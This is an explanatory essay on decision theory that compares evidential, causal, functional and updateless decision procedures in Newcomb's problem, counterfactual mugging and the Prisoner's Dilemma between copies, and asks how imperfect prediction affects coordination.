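# How agents that cannot fully predict each other can coordinate: updateless and acausal decision procedures in Newcomb-like problems

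## Newcomb's problem and what a decision procedure can influence

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will bring. Only the effects of an act matter in ordinary problems, but in a Newcomb-like problem something in the world also depends on the agent's decision in a way that does not involve the act's effects. For example, someone may have predicted the decision and acted on the prediction, or another agent may reason in the same way and so reach the same answer without any communication between the two. Philosophers have disagreed since the late 1960s about whether agents may rely on such links when they choose. If they may, some agents can cooperate without talking, signing anything or meeting.

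The physicist William Newcomb devised the original puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before leaving, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time in such cases put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

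The argument for taking both boxes is that the million is already in the opaque box or it is not, and nothing the agent does now will change that. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever she saw. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Philosophers have not settled the dispute. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 31% favoured two boxes and 21% one, and most of the others did not know the problem well enough or had not made up their minds.

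Two-boxers usually explain why they end up poorer by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, since she gives good options to people who will choose badly from them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a problem can be rigged to favour any rule, even one that picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. But they reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will decide, not to how it decides, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million. This is a good answer to the charge of rigging, but it doesn't quite refute the two-boxer, who can grant that it pays to be the sort of person who takes one box and still hold that the act itself forgoes $1,000. The two sides disagree about whether the act can be judged apart from the decision-making that the predictor foresaw.

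### Four rules for evaluating an option

Four theories make that disagreement precise. In all four, the agent lists the possible outcomes of each option, weights the value of each outcome by its probability if the agent takes that option, and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total. The theories differ in how they interpret "if", because they differ on what the agent should let vary and what it should hold fixed while it imagines taking the option.

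Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act it would most prefer to learn it had performed. To evaluate one-boxing, the agent supposes that it has one-boxed and updates all its beliefs accordingly, including its belief about whether the box is full. One-boxing is strong evidence for a full box, so its value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box.

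An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects. When it compares acts, it varies the act and whatever the act causes, and holds everything else fixed, including the contents of the opaque box. If the agent assigns probability p to that box being full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth more for every p, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

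An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure, rather than just its own act. A decision procedure is the computation that turns an agent's information into its choice. The same computation, or a model of it, may also run elsewhere, and an FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output in all those places at once. The predictor has an accurate model of the procedure, so her forecast varies with the agent's act. The expected payoffs are therefore the same as under EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

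Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A policy is a complete rule that specifies an act for every observation the agent might make, and a UDT agent follows the policy that looks best given its beliefs before it made any observations. It holds those beliefs fixed, along with whatever does not depend on its decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing relevant before it chooses, so a policy is just an act, and the answer is again to take one box.

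FDT has resembled EDT so far, but the two disagree when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone's reasoning. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion makes people like smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent treats smoking as evidence that it will get cancer. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) derives the condition under which an EDT agent abstains in a problem with the same structure. With these stakes, the agent abstains whenever smoking raises the probability it assigns to cancer by more than 0.001. CDT and FDT agents both smoke. The lesion does not model the agent or predict its choice, so an FDT agent has no reason to treat the lesion as depending on its decision.

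One can check that the difference is real by offering a CDT agent two binding commitments in advance. It would commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes her forecast, since that causes the box to be full. It would refuse to commit to not smoking, since that wouldn't prevent cancer. Defenders of EDT respond to the lesion problem with the tickle defence, arguing that an agent that notices its own craving already has the evidence of the lesion, so smoking adds none. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the versions of EDT that avoid the problem this way also two-box.

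### The Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies

The same problem can arise without a predictor, when an agent plays against a copy of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes two identical deterministic agents who play this game once, without communicating. Both are selfish, and each knows that the other is identical. In the table, p is the probability a CDT agent assigns to the predictor having filled the box or to the other player cooperating.

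| Rule | What varies with the option | Newcomb: one box / two boxes | Exact copies: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | everything for which the act is evidence | $990,000 / $11,000 | 2 / 1 |
| CDT | the act and its effects | $1,000,000p / $1,000,000p + $1,000 | 2p / 2p + 1 |
| FDT | the procedure's output and all that depends on it | $990,000 / $11,000 | 2 / 1 |
| UDT | the whole policy, judged by prior beliefs | $990,000 / $11,000 | 2 / 1 |

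The two columns of verdicts match because the dilemma between psychological twins is a version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit David Lewis with showing in 1979. Suppose the payoffs are changed to $1,000,000 each for mutual cooperation, $1,000 each for mutual defection, $1,001,000 for a lone defector and nothing for a lone cooperator. The twin's cooperation then corresponds to the million in the opaque box, and one's own defection corresponds to taking the extra thousand. Anyone who two-boxes because it pays more whatever the box contains should, by the same argument, defect against a twin.

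Many people who accept two-boxing find this harder to accept, because the copy is another agent in the same position, not a predictor that rewards irrational choices. The values a CDT agent compares also differ from what it will actually receive. With p at one half, it assigns 1 to cooperating and 2 to defecting, although cooperating will bring 2 and defecting 1. A causal theorist can answer that these values are what each act would bring if the other player's act stayed the same, and were never meant as forecasts. But with exact copies, the other player's act cannot stay the same while one's own changes, unless there is a malfunction, and it is hard to see why an agent should base its choice on a comparison that includes outcomes it knows to be impossible.

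CDT's advice can also depend on when the agent makes its choice. Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that somebody will copy it on Tuesday and that the two copies will play on Wednesday. On Monday it will rewrite itself to cooperate, because this causes both future players to cooperate and earns 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, it will decline the same rewrite on Wednesday morning, even with the same preferences, because there are now two agents and it can alter only one. Some causal theorists accept that the rational choice can change over time in this way. Soares and Fallenstein take it as a sign that something is wrong with CDT.

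The idea that similar reasoners should expect to reach similar conclusions is older than FDT. Douglas Hofstadter called it superrationality in the 1980s. He argued that players who know they all reason equally well should assume they will all reach the same answer, and should therefore pick the one that is best if everybody picks it. Altair names superrationality as the inspiration for timeless decision theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. The argument doesn't require perfect copies. Soares and Fallenstein would also cooperate with an opponent who is sure to match their choice only 90% of the time.

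### Counterfactual mugging

In the cases so far, the agent decides without knowing what the other side has done. Updatelessness matters when the agent does know, or knows something equally discouraging. The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest and very good predictor, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin and is asking for $100 because the coin came up tails. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent learns of the game only now, so it could not have signed a contract beforehand.

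Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and can no longer win the $10,000. CDT and EDT agents both refuse, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. A UDT agent follows the better policy and pays.

Dai describes how an agent could do this without a special exception. The agent regards the world as a set of programs that it cares about, some of which call its own decision procedure. Given an input such as "the coin came up tails", it keeps the programs in which the coin came up heads and considers what would follow, in every program, from each output it could give on that input. In the heads program, Omega computes what the agent would do on tails, so the output matters there too. The reference entry *updateless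 decision theory* states the same rule in terms of policies: the best agent is the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, as estimated by its prior beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation of FDT handles observations in nearly the same way, since the agent uses an observation to determine which output to set and removes nothing from its model. Choosing single acts differs from choosing whole policies only when copies of the agent have to do different things.

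Parfit's hitchhiker, a less exotic case, suggests that paying need not be madness. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. A CDT or EDT agent would gain nothing by paying once in the city. It knows this in the desert, so it cannot honestly promise to pay and is left there. Most people think one should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, where most people think one should take both. Because these intuitions change between cases with the same structure, they are poor evidence for either side.

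A symmetric version of the mugging removes luck from the outcome. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. Agents who pay gain $9,900 every time, and agents who refuse get nothing. This helps the case for paying, but in the original game an agent who pays on tails still loses $100, and Nesov rules out a parallel world where another version of the agent collects the winnings.

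A more awkward objection came from a reader of Nesov's post, who imagined a second being, "No-mega", that gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If q is the prior probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × q, so paying is better only while q is below about a third. An updateless agent cannot quite reply that Omega is the one who turned up, because it chose its policy by its prior beliefs. The policy is only as sensible as those beliefs, and the standpoint from which the agent judges is partly invented, since the agent never knew the rules of the game without also knowing the result of the toss. Somebody has to decide which facts the earlier standpoint includes, and there is no accepted rule for doing so.

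Perhaps the theories do not conflict, because UDT identifies the best policy while CDT and EDT identify the best act. The essay *coherent care* attributes this view to Daniel Herrmann, finds something similar in William MacAskill's critique of FDT, and argues against it. Even if the view is right, it does not help much with coordination. When the coin lands tails, the agent must either pay or keep the money, and what Omega would have done on heads depends on that choice, whatever the agent thinks of the policy.

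### Three ways to make the influence precise

Acausal influence is the difference an agent's choice makes to what the agent should expect about events that the choice cannot causally affect. There are three proposals for how the agent should work out these expectations.

The simplest is conditional probability, as in EDT: the influence of an act on a distant event is the change in the event's probability when one conditions on the act. This needs no theory of computation and works under any amount of uncertainty, but it counts correlation as influence even when the event does not depend on the act. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor finds out whether there is a scandal and demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse.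 An EDT agent that receives the demand pays, because paying is then proof that there is no scandal, even though the scandal never depended on the payment. An agent disposed to pay loses about $100.2 million on average, while an agent disposed to refuse loses $0.6 million. Conditional probability is also undefined for any act the agent is certain it will not take, because that act has probability zero.

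FDT replaces conditioning with an intervention on the procedure's output. Altair illustrates this with two calculating devices, one Mayan and one Chinese, that multiply 758,439 by 990,452 at the same time on opposite sides of the world. An observer may know both mechanisms perfectly and still not know the answer. Such uncertainty about what a fully specified computation outputs, due to limited time to compute, is called logical uncertainty. A diagram that contains only physical causes wrongly makes the two displays independent once the mechanisms are known, so seeing an odd third digit in China would not change the observer's estimate of the third digit in Mexico. Adding a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display, fixes this. An FDT agent likewise draws a node for the output of its procedure, with arrows to its own act, its copy's act and the predictor's forecast, and sets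 that node to each option in turn.

The difficulty is deciding where to draw the arrows. Statisticians have methods for inferring causal diagrams from data, but no one has a comparable method for diagrams of this kind, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for their functional decision theory (FDT). It is fairly clear what to draw for an exact copy of the agent, but much less clear for an opponent who relies on a rough impression of how the agent thinks. It is also strange to suppose that a deterministic function gives an output it does not give, which is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) criticizes how opaque this is and recasts FDT as a search that takes a computable model of the environment, tries every possible policy program in it, and keeps the one that earns the most.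 This version is easier to understand, but it does not remove the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a related rule and noticed that the predictor studied the agent doing the searching, not the candidate program, so one must still say how her forecast would have changed.

The third proposal, from Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), uses proof. It represents Newcomb's problem as a program that takes no inputs. The program runs a predictor, fills the opaque box unless the predictor's output is "two boxes", then runs the agent and adds up the winnings. No part of the program is marked as under the agent's control, and the predictor's code can look completely different from the agent's as long as the two always give the same output. The program's text already determines its result, so the proposal has to explain how the agent can control that result.

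Nesov answers that the agent does not know the result, and that it settles the truth of statements about its own output by deciding. So it looks for a proof that the world program returns 1,000,000 if its output is "one box" and 1,000 if its output is "two boxes". Nesov calls such a theorem a moral argument, since proving it justifies an act. When the agent then outputs "one box", the first condition is true, so the program returns 1,000,000. The agent does not need a diagram, because it finds any dependence of the predictor on the agent in the course of the proof.

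This method can go wrong because, in logic, a false premise implies anything. If the agent could prove beforehand that it would not take two boxes, it could also prove that taking two boxes yields a trillion dollars, and might take them for that reason. Normally the agent cannot prove what it will do until it has done it, and until then the imagined consequences of each option appear consistent. To guarantee that it finds no such proof early, the agent can follow a rule of immediately performing any act it proves it will not perform. If its reasoning is sound, it will then never find such a proof. The remaining limitation is more serious for agents with imperfect knowledge. The method relies on proofs, which require certainty, and Soares and Fallenstein note that it struggles when chance is involved or the required proof does not exist. It has worked much better between programs that can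 read each other's source code.

### Why two equals cannot simulate each other

Whether an agent reasons with conditional probabilities, arrows in a graph or theorems, it must know something about the other party. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a detailed model of the agent, while the agent knows little about the predictor except her record. Complete prediction in both directions would be the most favourable arrangement, but it is impossible for agents of equal size, at least if prediction means simulation.

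Suppose A decides by simulating B to the end and then responding, and B does the same with A. A's run includes all of B's run plus at least one more step, so A takes longer than B. By the same reasoning, B takes longer than A. Both cannot be true. In practice, A starts a simulation of B, which starts a simulation of A, and neither ever reaches a decision. Memory runs out too, because an agent that must store the complete working state of another agent with an equally large memory has no room left for its own work. Giving each agent the other's source code does not solve this, because even if the code is short, an agent still has to run it to learn its output by simulation.

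At least one side must therefore use less than a full simulation of the other. A commenter on Nesov's post remarked that an agent built as a theorem prover can better control the risk of running forever than one built as a simulator, because it is sometimes possible to prove what a program will do without running it. Exact copies need even less, because although neither can foresee its own choice or the other's, each knows that the two choices will be the same, which is enough for them to cooperate in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Most agents are neither copies nor provers, and must rely on the other's track record, a resemblance between them, or a rough idea of how the other thinks. For any such pair, one has to ask whether what each side knows about the other is enough for them to coordinate.

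## A predictor that is sometimes wrong

The predictor in the original puzzle is right 99% of the time, but the evidential argument for one box needs far less. Let p now stand for her accuracy, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. An EDT agent values one box at p × $1,000,000. It values two boxes at (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, since the million is there only if she made a mistake. One box comes out ahead when

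p × $1,000,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

which simplifies to 2p − 1 > 0.001, or p > 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin is enough.

The size of the influence is 2p − 1, which is the probability of a full box if the agent takes one box (p) minus the probability of a full box if it takes both (1 − p). It runs from 0 for a predictor who guesses to 1 for a perfect one. EDT recommends one box whenever the influence multiplied by the large prize exceeds the small prize, so the threshold for p depends only on the ratio of the prizes. If the large prize is 100 times the small one, p must exceed 0.505. At ten times it must exceed 0.55, and at twice 0.75. If the prizes are equal, EDT gives no reason to take only one box, even with a perfect predictor. CDT recommends both boxes at any accuracy. The same kind of arithmetic applies to players who know only how similar they are.

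The predictor's accuracy may also differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. The influence is then the sum of the two accuracies minus 1, so it depends only on their average. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) considers a predictor who is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. An EDT agent still takes one box, because its chance of the million is 20% if it takes one box and 10% if it takes both, even though it expects an 80% chance of leaving with nothing. Neal wonders whether all supporters of EDT would do this.

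Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. A 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which Neal discusses, casts some doubt on this. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice. Supposedly, 92% of earlier participants who took only the uncertain box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who also took the other box, which held 20 points. The claimed influence was thus 0.75, and EDT recommends taking one box whenever the influence is above 0.08. Of the participants, 65% took one box. But the program did not exist, the stakes were about a dollar, and nobody had long to think, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do on reflection.

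### Where the accuracy comes from

Two predictors can be equally accurate for different reasons. An agent using EDT needs to know only the predictor's accuracy, provided that figure applies to the agent, while an agent using FDT also needs to know how the predictor makes her forecasts.

Suppose the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's decision procedure, but an assistant then fills the box wrongly one time in five. An FDT agent treats its decision as setting both its own output and the copy's, so it values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000, just as an EDT agent does. It can also model the predictor as following the copy's output with probability 0.6 and otherwise tossing a coin, which gives the same 80% accuracy. In both cases, taking one box gives up $1,000 to raise the chance of the million by 60 percentage points.

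Some defenders of FDT conclude that a predictor's imperfection never matters in itself. They argue that any such problem can be split into cases where the predictor reasons correctly and cases where she does not. All the theories agree on how to combine the cases, so any disagreement between them must already arise with a perfect predictor. This argument works well for the careless assistant but is less convincing in general, because a forecast can be correct even if it would have stayed the same had the agent chosen otherwise.

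CDT normally recommends taking both boxes here too, but Neal argues that it recommends taking one if the predictor's simulation of the agent is detailed enough to be conscious. The agent cannot tell whether it is the real person or the simulation, and gives each a probability of one half. If it is the real person, leaving the transparent box costs $1,000. If it is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. The average gain from choosing one box is therefore $499,500. The argument assumes that a simulation of a mind is itself a mind, and that the simulated person cares what the real one wins. If the simulation cared only about itself, CDT would again recommend both boxes.

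FDT can also give advice that most people find appalling when the predictor's copy of the agent is nearly perfect. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes an agent who must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that it would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. An FDT agent still takes Left, because an agent disposed to take Left almost never finds a bomb there and saves $100. FDT would advise Right only if the agent valued its life at more than $10²⁶.

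MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb, so there is no uncertainty left to average over. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that FDT can look irrational in such unlikely branches because predictors who ask what an agent would do in a hypothetical case make the problem more like a game, as when someone must decide whether to pay a blackmailer. This explains why the disposition is useful, but the difficulty remains for the agent in front of the bomb. Like the agent who pays in counterfactual mugging, it accepts a loss for the sake of cases that it knows are not its own.

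A predictor can foresee an agent's choice without copying the whole agent. Some defenders of FDT imagine a weaker predictor than Omega, called Omicron, who could not foresee what picture an agent would draw but can easily foresee whether it will one-box. If the agent considers only the prizes and probabilities, it can choose by a short calculation that Omicron can also do. EDT recommends one box, and so does FDT as long as Omicron's calculation counts as the agent's own procedure. CDT recommends both boxes, and Neal's argument about simulations does not change this, because a short calculation is not a person the agent might turn out to be.

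Neal doubts that a predictor could be very accurate without simulating a person's thoughts in detail, because a chance memory or a broken pencil lead might change the person's mind. This seems right about people who are still wavering between theories, since their choice depends on much of their personality and recent reading. It seems less of a problem for an agent that has settled on a method and always applies it the same way.

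The predictor may also have no model of the agent's reasoning. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. As an invented example, suppose there are equal numbers of each, and 80% of Scots and 20% of the English take one box. The predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody else. She is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, so one-boxers receive $800,000 on average and two-boxers $201,000, exactly as with the careless assistant. Yet within each nation, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Scots get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and the English get $1,000 instead of nothing.

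On the most natural reading, FDT recommends taking both boxes in this case, because nothing the predictor does resembles running the agent's procedure. MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT two-boxes in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that a supporter of FDT could accept this verdict. That reply is consistent, but it makes FDT recommend the choice that leaves people poorer, and its supporters often point out in its favor that one-boxers leave richer.

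EDT's recommendation depends on how much the agent knows. A Scot who knows the predictor's rule already knows that the box is full, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds the same thing in a story by Christopher Viger and colleagues about an oracle, Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. The student knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so before choosing she can infer that the opaque box is empty. The 99% accuracy rate is for contestants in general, and she can't use it to judge what her own choice would show about the box.

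| How the predictor becomes 80% accurate | EDT | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| She runs the agent's procedure, and errors creep in afterwards | one box | one box | two boxes, or one if the agent may be the simulation |
| She models only the abstract problem | one box | one box, if her model counts as the same procedure | two boxes |
| She uses a trait, and the agent does not know what it predicts | one box | two boxes, on the natural reading | two boxes |
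| She uses a trait, and the agent knows its own trait and her rule | two boxes | two boxes | two boxes |

FDT's advice changes somewhere between the second and third rows, and MacAskill argues that no sharp line exists there. If a physical process, like the lesion in the smoking problem, both inclines people to take one box and puts the money in it, FDT treats the link as mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If the process instead works through a person who examines it, sees that it will produce a one-boxer and fills the box, FDT presumably recommends taking one box. But one can make that person gradually less sophisticated, until they barely understand what they are doing, or make the process itself gradually more like an agent, so at some point a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's advice.

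CDT's advice can also reverse after a small physical change, if the change alters what causes what. A better reply is that an FDT agent can be unsure whether the forecast depends on its procedure. Suppose it assigns probability r to this dependence, and ignores the correlation between forecast and choice if the dependence is absent. With an 80% accurate predictor, taking one box is better when r × 0.6 × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, or when r exceeds 1/600. As the process producing the forecast comes to resemble a predictor, r can rise gradually, and the value of taking one box rises with it.

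MacAskill would answer that r may not be the probability of any fact. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means the same thing in both places, but they run the same algorithm in different notation if the foreign convention is the reverse of ours. Nothing inside the machines determines which of these is true. Soares and Benjamin Levinstein concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full statement of FDT needs a theory of when algorithms are similar.

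### Whether introspection removes the correlation

EDT avoids that problem because it depends only on whether the agent's choice is evidence about the box. But the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued in the early 1980s that the choice is not evidence for an agent that understands itself. Their argument extends the tickle defence from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem.

Eells thought that a rational agent's beliefs and desires could play the same role as the smoker's craving. Whatever lets the predictor foresee the agent's choice must work through those beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows them, it already has all the evidence its choice could provide about the prediction. Its estimate of the influence drops to zero, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

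With the usual prizes, introspection has to be very thorough to change EDT's recommendation. EDT keeps recommending one box until the influence falls below 0.001. If the predictor is 80% accurate, introspection that removes 99% of the influence still leaves 0.006, six times the threshold.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that deliberation may stop before the agent is certain what it will do. In his model, the agent starts out unsure and shifts towards whichever option currently looks better. The correlation between its choice and the contents of the box is strongest while it is undecided and fades as it becomes certain of either act. At first, taking one box looks better, so the agent moves towards it. This weakens the correlation until the two options look equally good, and deliberation stops with the agent nearly certain to take one box. Only an agent that starts with a strong enough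 leaning towards two boxes becomes certain of taking both.

In Skyrms's model, the correlation depends only on how certain the agent is about what it will do, so it stops shrinking once that certainty stops changing. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, lets the correlation keep shrinking even when the options tie, because an agent whose choice would still be evidence about the box has more to learn about itself. The correlation then falls below the level at which the options tie, and taking two boxes looks better. The agent may lean towards one box for a while, but it ends up certain that it will take both. In the simplest version, it ends up thinking the million is as likely to be there as not. Under another set of assumptions, it becomes sure that the box is empty.

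This shows that an evidential reasoner can reach two-boxing by steps that make sense to it, but not that every such reasoner will, as Huttegger acknowledges. The predictor may know things about how the agent decides that the agent cannot discover by introspection. Huttegger says an agent acts "with integrity" if its choice rests only on its beliefs, desires and the decision rule it endorses. An agent that suspects other influences on its choices may still find that its choice is correlated with the prediction, and EDT may then recommend one-boxing.

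David Lewis had objected earlier that decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational and cannot measure their own desires exactly. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, whether or not real agents can follow them. This is a reasonable comparison, but the predictors worth worrying about often know something the agent does not.

A predictor might also rely on something that affects how the agent reasons. Neal describes a version of the smoking lesion in which everybody wants to smoke and has the same beliefs about the lesion. The lesion makes people more likely to reason in the way CDT recommends. Since everybody has the craving, it reveals nothing about who has the lesion, and an agent gets its first evidence about whether it has the lesion when it decides. The philosopher Arif Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd. Yet Neal notes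 that Ahmed says much the same about the Prisoner's Dilemma: if two players share a mechanism of deliberation, neither can discover what it will produce except by deliberating. The tickle defence is therefore weakest when the link between two agents is the reasoning itself, as it is between copies.

### Two approximations of one procedure

Agents linked by their reasoning are rarely exact copies, and some people who otherwise favour updateless theories think this is fatal to FDT. They object that its logical counterfactuals are brittle. Real agents only approximate an ideal decision procedure, by sampling a few possibilities, using rules of thumb and stopping when they run out of time. Two agents that approximate the same ideal will take different shortcuts, so strictly speaking they run different computations.

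In the kind of diagram FDT uses, an arrow runs from the ideal procedure to each agent's approximation of it, and another runs from each approximation to that agent's act. When an agent sets the output of its own approximation, the ideal procedure doesn't change, so the other agent's act doesn't change either. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma then gives the agent a better outcome whatever the other agent does, so an FDT agent defects.

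Conditional probability gives a different answer. Suppose each approximation matches the ideal 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and the agent initially thinks the ideal is equally likely to recommend cooperation or defection. If the agent cooperates, the ideal probably recommends cooperation, so the other agent probably cooperates too. The two acts match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is worth 2 × 0.905 = 1.81 and defecting is worth 0.905 × 1 + 0.095 × 3 = 1.19. An EDT agent therefore cooperates, even though an FDT agent finds no link between the two acts.

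The same difficulty affects Newcomb's problem. If the predictor models the agent's own approximation of the ideal decision procedure, her forecast depends on that approximation, and FDT recommends taking one box. If she is a good psychologist who uses her own shortcuts to work out what the ideal procedure recommends, her forecast and the agent's choice only share a source, and FDT may recommend taking both.

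The critics would keep the updateless choice of policies but evaluate each policy by conditional probability. This makes cooperation more robust, but it gives up FDT's simple explanation of why one should smoke in the lesion problem, so supporters of this approach rely on the tickle defence there. It also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two agents that began with different principles and improved them separately, instead of approximating a common ideal, might be only weakly correlated.

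FDT's best reply is that the computation two agents need to share can be very small. The agents may handle hard problems differently, but the standard Prisoner's Dilemma takes only a few steps of arithmetic, and both may carry out that part of the ideal procedure exactly. There is then an arrow from the ideal procedure's recommendation in this problem to each agent's act, however much the agents differ elsewhere. Omicron relies on the same fact.

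Critics answer that the slightest difference between two procedures makes them different computations, so the chance of an exact match is negligible. How likely a match must be to affect an agent's choice depends on the payoffs. Suppose an agent assigns probability r to the other player running the same computation, and otherwise treats the other's act as independent of its own. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating gains 1 if the computation is shared and loses 1 if it is not, so r must exceed one half to favor cooperating. With Newcomb's prizes and an otherwise perfect predictor, r need only exceed 0.001 to favor taking one box.

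The critics also seem to define a computation too narrowly. The Mayan and Chinese calculating devices multiply in different ways, yet both displays depend on the same product. One can likewise treat the shared node as a modelling tool and draw it wherever it helps predict what will happen. This answers the critics well when both agents are working out something with a definite result, but much less well when each makes a rough judgement, because the two judgements may have no common result to depend on.

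### A Newcomb problem that could actually happen

Neal asks what a predictor could do with present technology. Since EDT recommends taking one box even when predictions are only a little more than 50% accurate, the predictor could sort people into categories by schooling, height or brain volume, find out how often each category takes one box, and predict accordingly.

Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the remaining 20% to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, she is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. She can equalize the two accuracies by forecasting one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. She is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. To collect the figures, she would have to deceive some early participants into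 thinking she could already predict them, and repeat the exercise until her announced accuracy matched her actual accuracy. This involves nothing supernatural, though it would be expensive and unethical.

The participants must also think that the accuracy applies to them. Neal shows that it applies if they do not know their own category, or if they know it but have no information that distinguishes it from the others. Private knowledge can give them a reason to doubt that it applies. For example, someone who thinks of an unusually clever argument for taking both boxes may doubt that a predictor who knows only their height and schooling has allowed for it.

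Neal argues that people in this situation should take both boxes. To bring out the intuition, he introduces an "impersonal" version in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. She estimates the share of a population that would take one box, and fills every participant's box if that share is above half. Participants learn only that it is either R or 1 − R, say 80% or 20%. One who considers both equally likely, and regards herself as typical, will treat her own choice as evidence about the majority. If she takes one box, the probability that most people do so is

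(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000, as in the standard version with an 80% accurate predictor. But in this version, either everybody's opaque box is full or nobody's is. Either way, people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. One-boxers can no longer argue that they end up richer, and Neal sides with CDT.

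Neal then applies the same conclusion to the standard version with categories. In both versions, the participant's choice is evidence about the box only because unknown common causes affect both her and the people whose choices the predictor studied. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet and reading. A participant does not know which differences matter or which the predictor uses. Neal argues that if she knew every causal connection, she would clearly take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible set of connections, he concludes that she should take both without knowing them.

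Ahmed rejects this kind of inference. Before the participant learns the connections, her choice is evidence about the box, and afterwards it is not, so she faces two different problems that may have different answers. Insisting otherwise assumes that EDT is wrong. This reply is fair, but it has the odd consequence that an EDT agent would sometimes refuse free information, and even pay to avoid it. Suppose a free test would reveal a gene on which the predictor relies, and the participant thinks the "full" and "empty" variants equally likely. After the test she would take both boxes whatever it showed, so taking the test has an expected value of $501,000, while remaining ignorant and taking one box has an expected value of $800,000.

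One-boxers also have an argument in the impersonal version. Two-boxers do better within any one population, but across many populations one-boxers do better on average, because they are more likely to belong to populations in which the box is full. Neal accepts the corresponding point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperators may do better because they tend to come from cooperative groups, but replies that nobody controls which group they belong to.

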